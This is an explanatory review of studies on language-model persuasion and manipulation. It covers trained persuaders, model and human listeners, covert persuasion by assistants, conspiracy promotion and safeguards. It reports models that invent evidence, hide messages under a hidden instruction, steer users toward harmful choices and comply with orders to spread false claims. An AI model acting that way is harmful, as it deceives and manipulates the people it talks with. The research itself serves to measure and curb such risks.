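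| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 25.8 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 6.7 |
| Trained on the decision only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Trained on the decision and strategy score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Trained on changes in attitude only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| Trained on all three (PROBE-RPO) | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |

The gain came from turning undecided listeners into accepting ones, while rejections became slightly more common. With only a final reward, all four attempts at a scenario earned the same amount 21% of the time, which left the persuader nothing to learn from them. The rewards for individual turns still differed across most of these attempts, which accounts for part of the benefit. The 17-point lead over the next-best version may be somewhat too large, because each training run's best-scoring version was chosen on the same 120 scenarios used for the comparison, and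 each acceptance rate has a standard error of up to 4.6 points.

The trained persuader asked an open question about the listener's concerns in about 80% of its first turns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Every persuader's prompt included the advice "Diagnose first", and the judge's strategy score also rewarded diagnosing before arguing. Training therefore seems to have strengthened a habit that Liu and colleagues had asked for, although they describe it as a result of reinforcement learning without explicit instruction.

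Improving the listener's attitude also did not reliably get it to agree. Diagnostic questions were associated with the largest gains in measured attitude but had no significant link to acceptance. Spelling out who would do what, and by when, was associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance but the smallest gains in attitude. When the researchers doubled the weight on attitude, the persuader improved listeners' attitudes nearly as much as before but, at the same point in training, got full acceptance only 25% of the time.

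### Training against a listener that learns

The listeners in these studies stayed the same while the persuader improved. A persuader can do well against a fixed listener by repeating one good strategy, but it has an incentive to vary its strategy if the listener also learns.

Suppose that the listener can check either credentials or reasoning, and that the persuader's chance of success depends on both sides' choices:

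| | Listener checks credentials | Listener checks reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader appeals to authority | 20% | 80% |
| Persuader gives a reasoned argument | 60% | 40% |

The persuader should always appeal to authority against a listener that always checks reasoning. But a listener that learns will start checking credentials, and the persuader's success rate will drop to 20%. If the persuader always gives a reasoned argument instead, the listener can hold it to 40% by checking reasoning. If the persuader chooses at random, appealing to authority a quarter of the time and giving a reasoned argument otherwise, it succeeds 50% of the time whatever the listener checks. The listener can hold the persuader to the same 50% by choosing at random to check credentials half the time and reasoning the other half. When both sides do this, neither can do better if only it changes its strategy, which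 is called a Nash equilibrium.

*Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea in a method called GAIA. Two small models choose the next strategy, one for the persuader and one for the listener, and a larger language model writes the messages. The persuader's model first receives a guess at the listener's emotions, goals and likely next move. The two small models then train against each other, where every gain for one counts as a loss for the other, and the persuader faces a varied set of listeners.

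Training stops when the pair is close to an equilibrium. If *V*(π, μ) is the persuader's expected reward when it follows policy π and the listener follows μ, the condition is that for all alternatives π′ and μ′,

$$V(\pi', \mu) - \varepsilon \;\le\; V(\pi, \mu) \;\le\; V(\pi, \mu') + \varepsilon$$

Neither side can then gain more than a small amount, ε, by changing its policy alone. The researchers check this by training each side further while the other stays fixed. This check is weaker than a proof because the extra training might miss a better policy.

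GAIA succeeded in 69% of price negotiations, 64% of attempts to soften online hate speech and 56% of requests for charitable donations, beating the strongest earlier method by 3 to 4 points on each task. Its lead on hate speech was larger with the toughest listeners (49% versus 44%) than with the weakest (60% versus 58%). Removing the listener's strategy model during training lowered success rates by 5 to 6 points on negotiation and hate speech. Training with one listener instead of several lowered them by 3 points on negotiation and 1 on hate speech. The listener's ability to fight back therefore seems to have mattered more than variety among listeners, although the differences are small.

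Wang and colleagues report success rates but not the mix of strategies, so it is unclear whether GAIA's persuader became less repetitive. Researchers can also reward variety directly. Dalmiere and colleagues mention an earlier persuader whose reward had five parts, including one for not repeating itself.

### Adapting to listeners or exploiting a weakness

A trained persuader might have learned to work out what each listener needs, or it might have found one weakness in the listener it trained with. Testing it on new listeners helps show which happened. Liu and colleagues did this with 60 of their scenarios, and the table shows the percentage of conversations that ended in full acceptance.

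| Persuader | Qwen3-14B (the training listener) | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B trained with PROBE-RPO | 52 | 75 | 45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no extra training | 23 | 23 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no extra training | 22 | 38 | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 18 | 12 | 10 |

The trained persuader had the highest rate with all three listeners, so its success did not depend on a quirk of Qwen3-14B. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, persuaders trained against Llama-3.1-8B also became more effective against Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. But the trained persuader's lead in PersuArena depends on what counts as success. When conditional acceptances also counted, it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna at 77% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the listener.

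All the PersuArena listeners followed the same written procedure for deciding when to accept. The persuader may have learned to satisfy that procedure, for example by offering a concrete plan that answers each stated concern, and the same approach would work on any model that follows the procedure. Models may also share weaknesses. If most of them accept invented evidence that they can't check, a persuader that invents evidence will succeed with unseen listeners without adapting to any of them.

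Some of what the prosecutors learned looks specific to the test. Wei and colleagues quote one telling the juror, "I urge you to update your belief". That would be an odd thing to say to a human jury, but it suits a juror model that has to report a probability after each turn.

The PROBE-RPO persuader's success varied across the four hidden listener profiles. With Qwen3-14B as the listener, it won full acceptance from 64% of those whose identity was at stake and 60% of those with firm beliefs, but from only 24% of those with mixed feelings, no more than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Its diagnostic questions evidently helped more with some kinds of listener than with others. The low rate for mixed feelings may be specific to Qwen3-14B, since the persuader did much better with that profile when GPT-5.6 Luna played the listener, though that comparison rests on only eight scenarios.

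A more direct test of whether a persuader fits its arguments to the listener would be to take those it wrote after questioning one listener and send them to another who resists for a different reason. If they worked just as well, the questions would have added little. A drop in success would show that the persuader had fitted its arguments to the first listener, which a high success rate with unseen listeners can't show.

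## What changes when the listener is a person

Most of the listeners so far have been models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, warns in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that simulations with model listeners are unrealistic and can't reliably represent what people believe. Two 2026 studies tested this by comparing model listeners with people.

### Model listeners and human listeners

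*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to change it, and mark any reply that succeeds. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

The best model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the posters on about 59% of replies, and the worst, GPT-4o-mini, on about 54%. Guessing would give 50%. The paper reports this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, kappa equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of replies on which model and poster agreed.

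These low figures don't prove that models are poor stand-ins for people in general. Nobody tested how well one person could predict another's response to the same replies, and a poster's response may depend on experiences the poster didn't mention. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, but this would also happen if they all predicted an average reader well and individual posters differed from that average.

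Replies whose vocabulary differed more from the original post were more likely to persuade people (odds ratio 1.15) but less likely to persuade the models (0.91). Confident words such as "certainly" helped slightly with people and made no clear difference to the models. The models also responded less to purely emotional replies, although there were only about 60 of these, or 1% of the sample.

Models mostly make the same main argument when they write essays on the same question. If people reward novelty, a persuader that always makes the usual argument may do worse with them than a test on models suggests. But the researchers compared each reply only with the original post, so an argument that many people make could still be new to the poster.

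The models' answers also depended heavily on the role they played. The paper's error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies when it played the poster, but about 20% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. The researchers link this to sycophancy, since a model that plays the poster faces the argument directly and tends to give in.

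PersuasionTrace, the platform behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tracks people's beliefs through a conversation. The researchers sorted 84 people who had talked with GPT-5 into two groups by how their beliefs changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, 44 people moved an average of 0.04 toward GPT-5's side, and the other 40 moved an average of 0.44. The second group moved most in the early turns and then moved partly back. The sorting method always produces the number of groups it is set to produce, so there may be no sharp line between the two, but the overall average of 0.23 describes neither well.

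The researchers also built simulated listeners and paired them with a persuader that only repeated one sentence every turn, saying that the claim was true or false. Ordinary model listeners changed their beliefs more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, the listener's belief changed by 0.003 after four turns with GPT-5 and by 0.89 after four turns of repetition. When the researchers ranked six persuaders, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the repeating persuader came second with an ordinary model listener and first with a listener whose instructions described how the relevant beliefs were connected.

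Bare repetition came last with a third kind of listener, which stores its beliefs as linked probabilities (a Bayesian network) and updates them by a fixed rule. This is partly because the rule responds to the separate arguments in a message, and a bare restatement contains hardly any. The network also predicted individual people's changes of belief only slightly better than the ordinary model listener did, with an average error of 0.143 compared with 0.145. Nobody tried bare repetition on people, so we don't know whether they would resist it. Still, the ranking of persuaders depends on how researchers simulate the listener, and bare repetition may work on ordinary model listeners but fail with people.

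### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on factual questions with 1,242 people. Of these, 354 were persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

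Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others paired the right answer with an invented one, such as Port Vila and "Port Alba" for the capital of Vanuatu, and the rest asked for short-term forecasts. For each question, the software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist bad advice. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not give helpful advice.

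| Result (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz takers followed the advice, all questions | 67.5 | 59.9 |
| Followed the advice when it was right | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong | 45.7 | 35.4 |
| Answered correctly after right advice | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Answered correctly after wrong advice | 55.1 | 62.4 |

The first three rows give compliance, the share of questions on which quiz takers chose the persuader's answer. Like the success rate in the Danube trial, compliance includes people who would have given that answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, so they chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The last two rows show the effect of persuasion better. Wrong advice from Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as wrong advice from people (8 points).

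Claude's lead over human persuaders was more robust when it argued for wrong answers. After Liu and colleagues removed 12 very easy questions, its lead in compliance with right advice shrank to 2.7 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant, while its lead with wrong advice stayed at about 10 points. Similarly, in a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 was no more persuasive than humans overall, but it was more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% compliance compared with 28.2%). That comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the first experiment, so listeners were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

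### Repetition or distrust

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about 1 point per question, which leaves roughly 4 points on the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at 7 points and fell by 0.8 points per question. Compliance with human persuaders did not change.

Repetition could explain this, since each quiz taker heard from the same persuader ten times. Liu and colleagues first checked for repeated wording by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, a ratio that falls when words are repeated. The ratio stayed stable throughout the quiz for Claude and the human persuaders, and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

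They also measured the share of words in each message that the persuader had used in earlier messages to the same person. The share was 43.4% for people, 44.5% for Claude and 49.7% for DeepSeek, and it rose faster over the quiz for people than for either model. Longer messages are more likely to reuse words, and Claude wrote about 70 words per question while people wrote 14. Allowing for length, Claude may have reused words less than people did. Reused words are therefore a poor explanation for a decline that affected only the models.

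A third measure gave a different result. Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to list and count the repetitive grammatical or rhetorical features in each conversation. The average was 3.12 for people, 5.31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.74 for DeepSeek. This measure comes closer to what a person might notice as a repetitive style, because a persuader who opened every message with the same kind of confident correction could score high even if the words were different each time.

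But the count has no correction for length either, and a conversation with five times as many words has more chances to include repetitive features. It is also a single total for the whole conversation, so it can't show whether repetition increased as compliance fell. The obvious next test is whether quiz takers with more repetitive persuaders became less compliant, which Liu and colleagues did not report.

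There is better evidence that quiz takers learned to distrust the models. Liu and colleagues looked for moments when a persuader argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. After such a moment, compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%, and with DeepSeek from 67.0% to 57.4%. Some of the drop could have occurred because knowledgeable people reach such a moment sooner and comply less in general. But that would also lower compliance with human persuaders, which hardly changed (60.0% before, 59.1% after).

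Compliance also fell mainly when Claude's advice was wrong, by 1.58 points per question, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.45 points when it was right. If quiz takers had tired of Claude's style, which was presumably the same for both kinds of advice, or had come to distrust Claude in general, compliance should have fallen for both. More likely, they got better at recognizing Claude's false arguments, perhaps because they had caught it making one.

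Knowing that the persuader was an AI doesn't seem to be the reason. About half of the people with a human partner thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied as much as the others did.

The experiment is a weak test of repetition because the instructions told the models not to waste time on "repetitions of previous messages". Without this instruction, a persuader might have repeated itself more and lost its lead faster.

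### Models against champion debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders in the quiz had money at stake but no special skill. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade for a living or compete at it. The study, from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 listeners.

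In the first three of its four experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell listeners which. The table shows how much human persuaders shifted the ratings compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and how much more the models shifted them.

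| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They improved by 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

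Slowing the models down and shortening their replies closed the gap. The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to about 55 words and a 92-second delay, the models did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and the number of claims a fact-checker could test fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

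Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models win by giving more information faster. The evidence supports this well as a description of their advantage, but the number of claims can't fully explain it. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of 4 to 5. The slowed models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and persuaded no better. Slowing the models changed the length and timing of their messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three.

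Liu and colleagues had suggested Claude's more certain tone as another explanation for its lead in the quiz. Its heavier use of words like "absolutely" and "completely" statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of that lead. The later study doesn't support this as a general rule. Its models used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for the use of these words did not reduce the models' lead.

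The result is also relevant to strategy concentration. In all three experiments on attitudes, the models were told to use one strategy, providing information, with every listener and on every proposal. The human persuaders could vary their approach, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. In the first two experiments, the models were more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

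A persuader can therefore succeed with people using a single strategy, as long as it is a good one. Hackenburg and colleagues chose theirs because it had worked best in earlier research. They did not measure repetition within a dialogue, and a persuader with 37 claims can keep to one strategy for six turns without repeating a point.

Listeners in these experiments were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. This may be why distrust built up in the quiz but might not in a political discussion. Quiz takers already knew many of the answers and could catch the model's errors, while few people can check a stream of figures about public policy as they read it.

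The fourth experiment measured behavior. Listeners received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. When the researchers contacted the listeners again five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

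### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a topic that the persuader needed to discuss. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for an opening. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for their own purposes. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

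- For the covert group, the assistant argued against the user's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally, at most once per conversation.
- The control group used the assistant without this instruction.
- The overt group also used the ordinary assistant, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

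Universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, was a favourable topic for persuasion because few Americans have firm opinions on it and it fits into conversations about work, money and AI.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on the survey's five-point scale), and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.49 points). Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion changed the vote by 1 percentage point, and the overt conversation changed it by 21.

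One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never saw the assistant mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added economic news and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which nearly doubled the share by the end. The average effect on a group depends on how many people the message reaches and how much it moves them:

$$\text{average effect} = \text{share reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

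The covert instruction had an average effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the overt conversation's 0.36. It raised the share of people who read the assistant arguing its assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was 0.034/0.51, or just under 0.07. If the covert messages had moved these people as much as the overt conversation did, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18. Limited reach therefore explains only a factor of about two in the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of about five is due to the messages' smaller effect on the people who read them.

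Timing accounts for some of that difference. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately, whereas a user in the covert condition might have last read about basic income weeks before the final survey. In a side experiment during the first four weeks, they had the assistant praise social media to users paid to discuss it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, a loss of 40%. If the overt effect faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, three times the covert effect on the users it reached.

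The content of the messages probably matters more. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per overt conversation. If large amounts of information persuade people, as the comparison with debaters suggests, a passing remark would do little to change their minds.

Velez and colleagues also report that more exposure did not produce a larger effect. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up, and compared the third of users with the highest predictions, who had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, with the third with the lowest, who had 0.78. This is weak evidence that repeating the message is useless, because if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 standard deviations, which the experiment was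 too small to detect.

Even with persuasion this restrained, users in the covert group were more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them (by about 0.12 standard deviations on each question) and less willing to keep using it or recommend it (by 0.11). But they did not trust it measurably less or send it significantly fewer messages during the eight weeks.

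### What laboratory effects imply outside the laboratory

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that persuasive AI poses to democracy. Their reasoning follows an earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which says that to be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying participants to receive the message.

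Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly accepts the laboratory results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), but considers getting people's attention the harder problem. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaign methods, once the cost of reaching people is included. Although a model can write arguments for almost nothing, a campaign that used one would save only a quarter to a half of its costs.

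Others draw more worrying conclusions from the same experiments. In response to the study of expert persuaders, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that people will have to decide what to do with this technology, and that failing to decide is also a choice. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that influence could shift to whoever has the best models, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also acknowledge that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from unpaid people.

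The two sides are partly considering different routes of persuasion. The field experiment tested a scenario in which a company secretly changes the instructions of a general-purpose assistant. Such an assistant can't argue at length without exposing the change, and its users seldom bring up politics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics, public policy or social issues in 5.75%.

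A campaign that openly texts voters can raise the subject itself. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. The low rate of openings in the field experiment is weak evidence of how many people would answer such a text or how long they would stay in the conversation. Estimating how much these texts persuade voters would require both numbers, along with the effect of the conversation and how quickly it fades.

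The field experiment could also understate what a determined company could do with an assistant. Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions, not the model's training, and they removed remarks that seemed forced. People might also trust an assistant more after years of use than after four weeks. But other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, encouraged economic topics, and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They expect even smaller effects in a high-profile election.

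They also point out that an effect as small as the one they measured could decide a close vote. It is still uncertain whether covert persuasion would change votes at all. The 95% interval around the 1-point change on the ballot question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so it includes both no effect and an effect large enough to swing many elections.

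## Misuse for manipulation and the safeguards against it

Persuasive ability is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or harm. In the DPO training that Ju and colleagues designed, the preferred message is whichever one the listener accepted, whether or not its claim is true. The same four steps could train a model to correct people's mistakes if true answers replaced the false ones, or to spread false claims about vaccines.

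Ju and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their method for "malicious alignment", and they call for safeguards on preference training, particularly for models that anyone can download. Their training would be of little use to a manipulator, because it hardly changed the persuaders' success rates. Wei and colleagues' reinforcement learning is more worrying, since it taught prosecutors in simulated trials to invent evidence without being instructed to deceive.

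An honest persuader might still have an advantage, because true claims usually have more evidence behind them and people can often tell strong arguments from weak ones. But a persuader that is free to lie can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared these two advantages in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

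### Promoting and correcting conspiracy theories

The study covers four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. They kept only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75, so that belief had room to rise or fall. This means the results don't show how firm believers or firm sceptics would respond. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

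In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It raised belief in a theory by 13.6 points when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 when arguing against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Standard GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment (11.9 points up and 12.9 down). On average, then, the chatbots were not measurably more persuasive when they argued for the truth.

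Very large changes were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16% of these participants moved at least 40 points toward the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale could explain part of the difference, because the average starting rating was 55, so more people had room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

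People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while frequent users were harder to move. Political views made no reliable difference. In the first two experiments, participants also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. (A later passage in the paper, which pools all four experiments, reports the opposite without explaining why.)

The conversations had a less even effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. No model that argued for a theory raised the share of supportive posts by more than 9 points. People may be more cautious about what they share than about what they privately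 believe, but the experiment did not test this with real posts.

The damage was also reversible, at least immediately afterward. Participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the chatbot might have lied, then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the first chatbot's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

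The conditions for the correction were ideal, because it came within minutes from a model that had read the whole conversation and the persuader's instructions. Someone who talks to a manipulative chatbot outside a study may never find out that they need a correction.

### Steering personal decisions

A manipulator may care more about what people buy or do than about what they believe. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For instance, someone choosing a fitness tracker could pick a suitable product, one that probably didn't exist, one with too many features for the budget, or a cheap one with a costly subscription. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a close friend, the harmful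 options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o and rated them again. One version of GPT-4o gave neutral help. A second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics. The table shows how often participants switched to a harmful option.

| Assistant | Financial decisions (%) | Emotional decisions (%) |
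|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 12.8 |
| Hidden goal | 61.4 | 42.3 |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6 | 41.5 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for financial decisions, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal. The hidden goal therefore had a large effect, of either 27 or 33 percentage points. The effect would probably be smaller for real purchases, because participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary person and had no money at stake.

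Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to cause harm and that sophisticated tactics add little. Their experiment shows only that giving the assistant a list of tactics added little. It doesn't show that manipulation works without tactics, because the assistant without the list was still told to consider the user's emotions and personality weaknesses before choosing a strategy. GPT-4o was also trained on plenty of text about manipulation, so it may have used many of the same tactics without the list.

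The list did make the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants whose assistant had the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose assistant did not. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so more people may have been suspicious. Even so, at least three-quarters of participants in every group described their manipulative assistant as helpful.

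As in everyday conversations, the assistant with the list relied mostly on a few tactics, and the mix changed with the topic. It used what the researchers call pleasure induction in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about money. It used diversion and false urgency more often when the subject was money.

A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The conversations concerned public policy, finance or health. Afterward, participants could commit to an action or spend money on it, and some of these choices had real consequences. In one condition, the model had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information.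 A control group read information cards that favored one side.

The model could change both beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict the size of the change. Results also differed by subject and country. A safeguard that removes most of the manipulative tactics from a conversation therefore may not remove most of the model's influence.

### Willingness to manipulate

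Akbulut and colleagues measure the frequency of tactics separately because they regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails. Kowal and colleagues similarly argue for counting attempts at persuasion, because a message that fails with one person may work on someone more vulnerable, and a model can send it to thousands of people at almost no cost.

In one test, GPT-4o tried to persuade a simulated user on most of the plainly harmful topics. Some other models from 2024 and 2025 did so less often. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30% of these topics, while OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku almost always refused on subjects such as human trafficking and torture.

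A single model's willingness to persuade also depended on which model played the user. Given the same topics and instructions, GPT-4o openly refused on 28% of the harmful topics when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but on only 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

Kowal and colleagues tested whether a model follows an explicit order to persuade, which covers misuse by people. A model that manipulates without such an order would be a different problem. Zaman and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying the instructions from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission. Their finding that rankings in one setting barely predict those in another comes from the permissive instructions. The results under the ban show how well a ban works.

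All six models obeyed the ban in the sales conversations. Five of the six also largely obeyed the ban in the inbox task, which included a hidden instruction to withhold messages about one topic from the user. But Meta's Llama 3.3 70B hid messages about that topic about 20 percentage points more often than other messages, even when told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message. When it had permission to manipulate, the gap rose to 72 points.

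Telling models what they would be judged on had little effect in the four settings, out of six, where this was tested. The researchers restated an objective in stronger terms, as companies often do when they tell a chatbot that user satisfaction is its main measure of performance. A penalty that reduced the model's score worked far better. In the negotiation, a large penalty for overstating their valuations nearly eliminated the behavior in five models, though again not in Llama. A company that wants an honest sales assistant should probably forbid deception outright instead of telling the assistant that honesty is part of its evaluation.

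### Refusing or correcting

The fourth conspiracy experiment shows how much difference a developer's safeguards can make. Costello and colleagues told four models to promote the theory and invent evidence if necessary. The models dated from early 2026 or shortly before and ran with their normal safety settings.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory (%) | Supporting claims that were false (%) | Change in belief (points) |
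|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 41 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 89 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 4 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in only 16% of conversations. In 63%, it argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, much as GPT-5.6 Sol corrected most of the false claims in the test of fifteen models. Participants believed the theory less at the end than at the start. A correction is better for the person in the conversation than a refusal, which would have left the belief unchanged.

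A model that corrects instead of refusing misleads people when it is wrong. The fact-check rated 2% of the theories as true, and a model that argues against whatever sounds like a conspiracy theory would argue against those too. Whoever gave the instruction can also see from a refusal that the model has not followed it, but may not notice a correction until someone reads the conversation.

Both responses depend on the model recognizing that something is wrong. That is fairly easy when it is told to convince people that the moon landing was faked. It is harder when it is told to recommend a certain fitness tracker, because shops have legitimate reasons to promote their own products, and the model may lack the information to tell that the product is a bad choice for this customer. A model that refused every instruction to favor one option could not help with ordinary advertising and fundraising.

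### Requiring accurate claims

An accuracy rule lets a model argue either side but restricts how it argues. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The table compares this experiment with the first two.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting a theory (%) | Effect of promoting it (points) | Effect of arguing against it (points) |
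|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with the accuracy rule | 5.9 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

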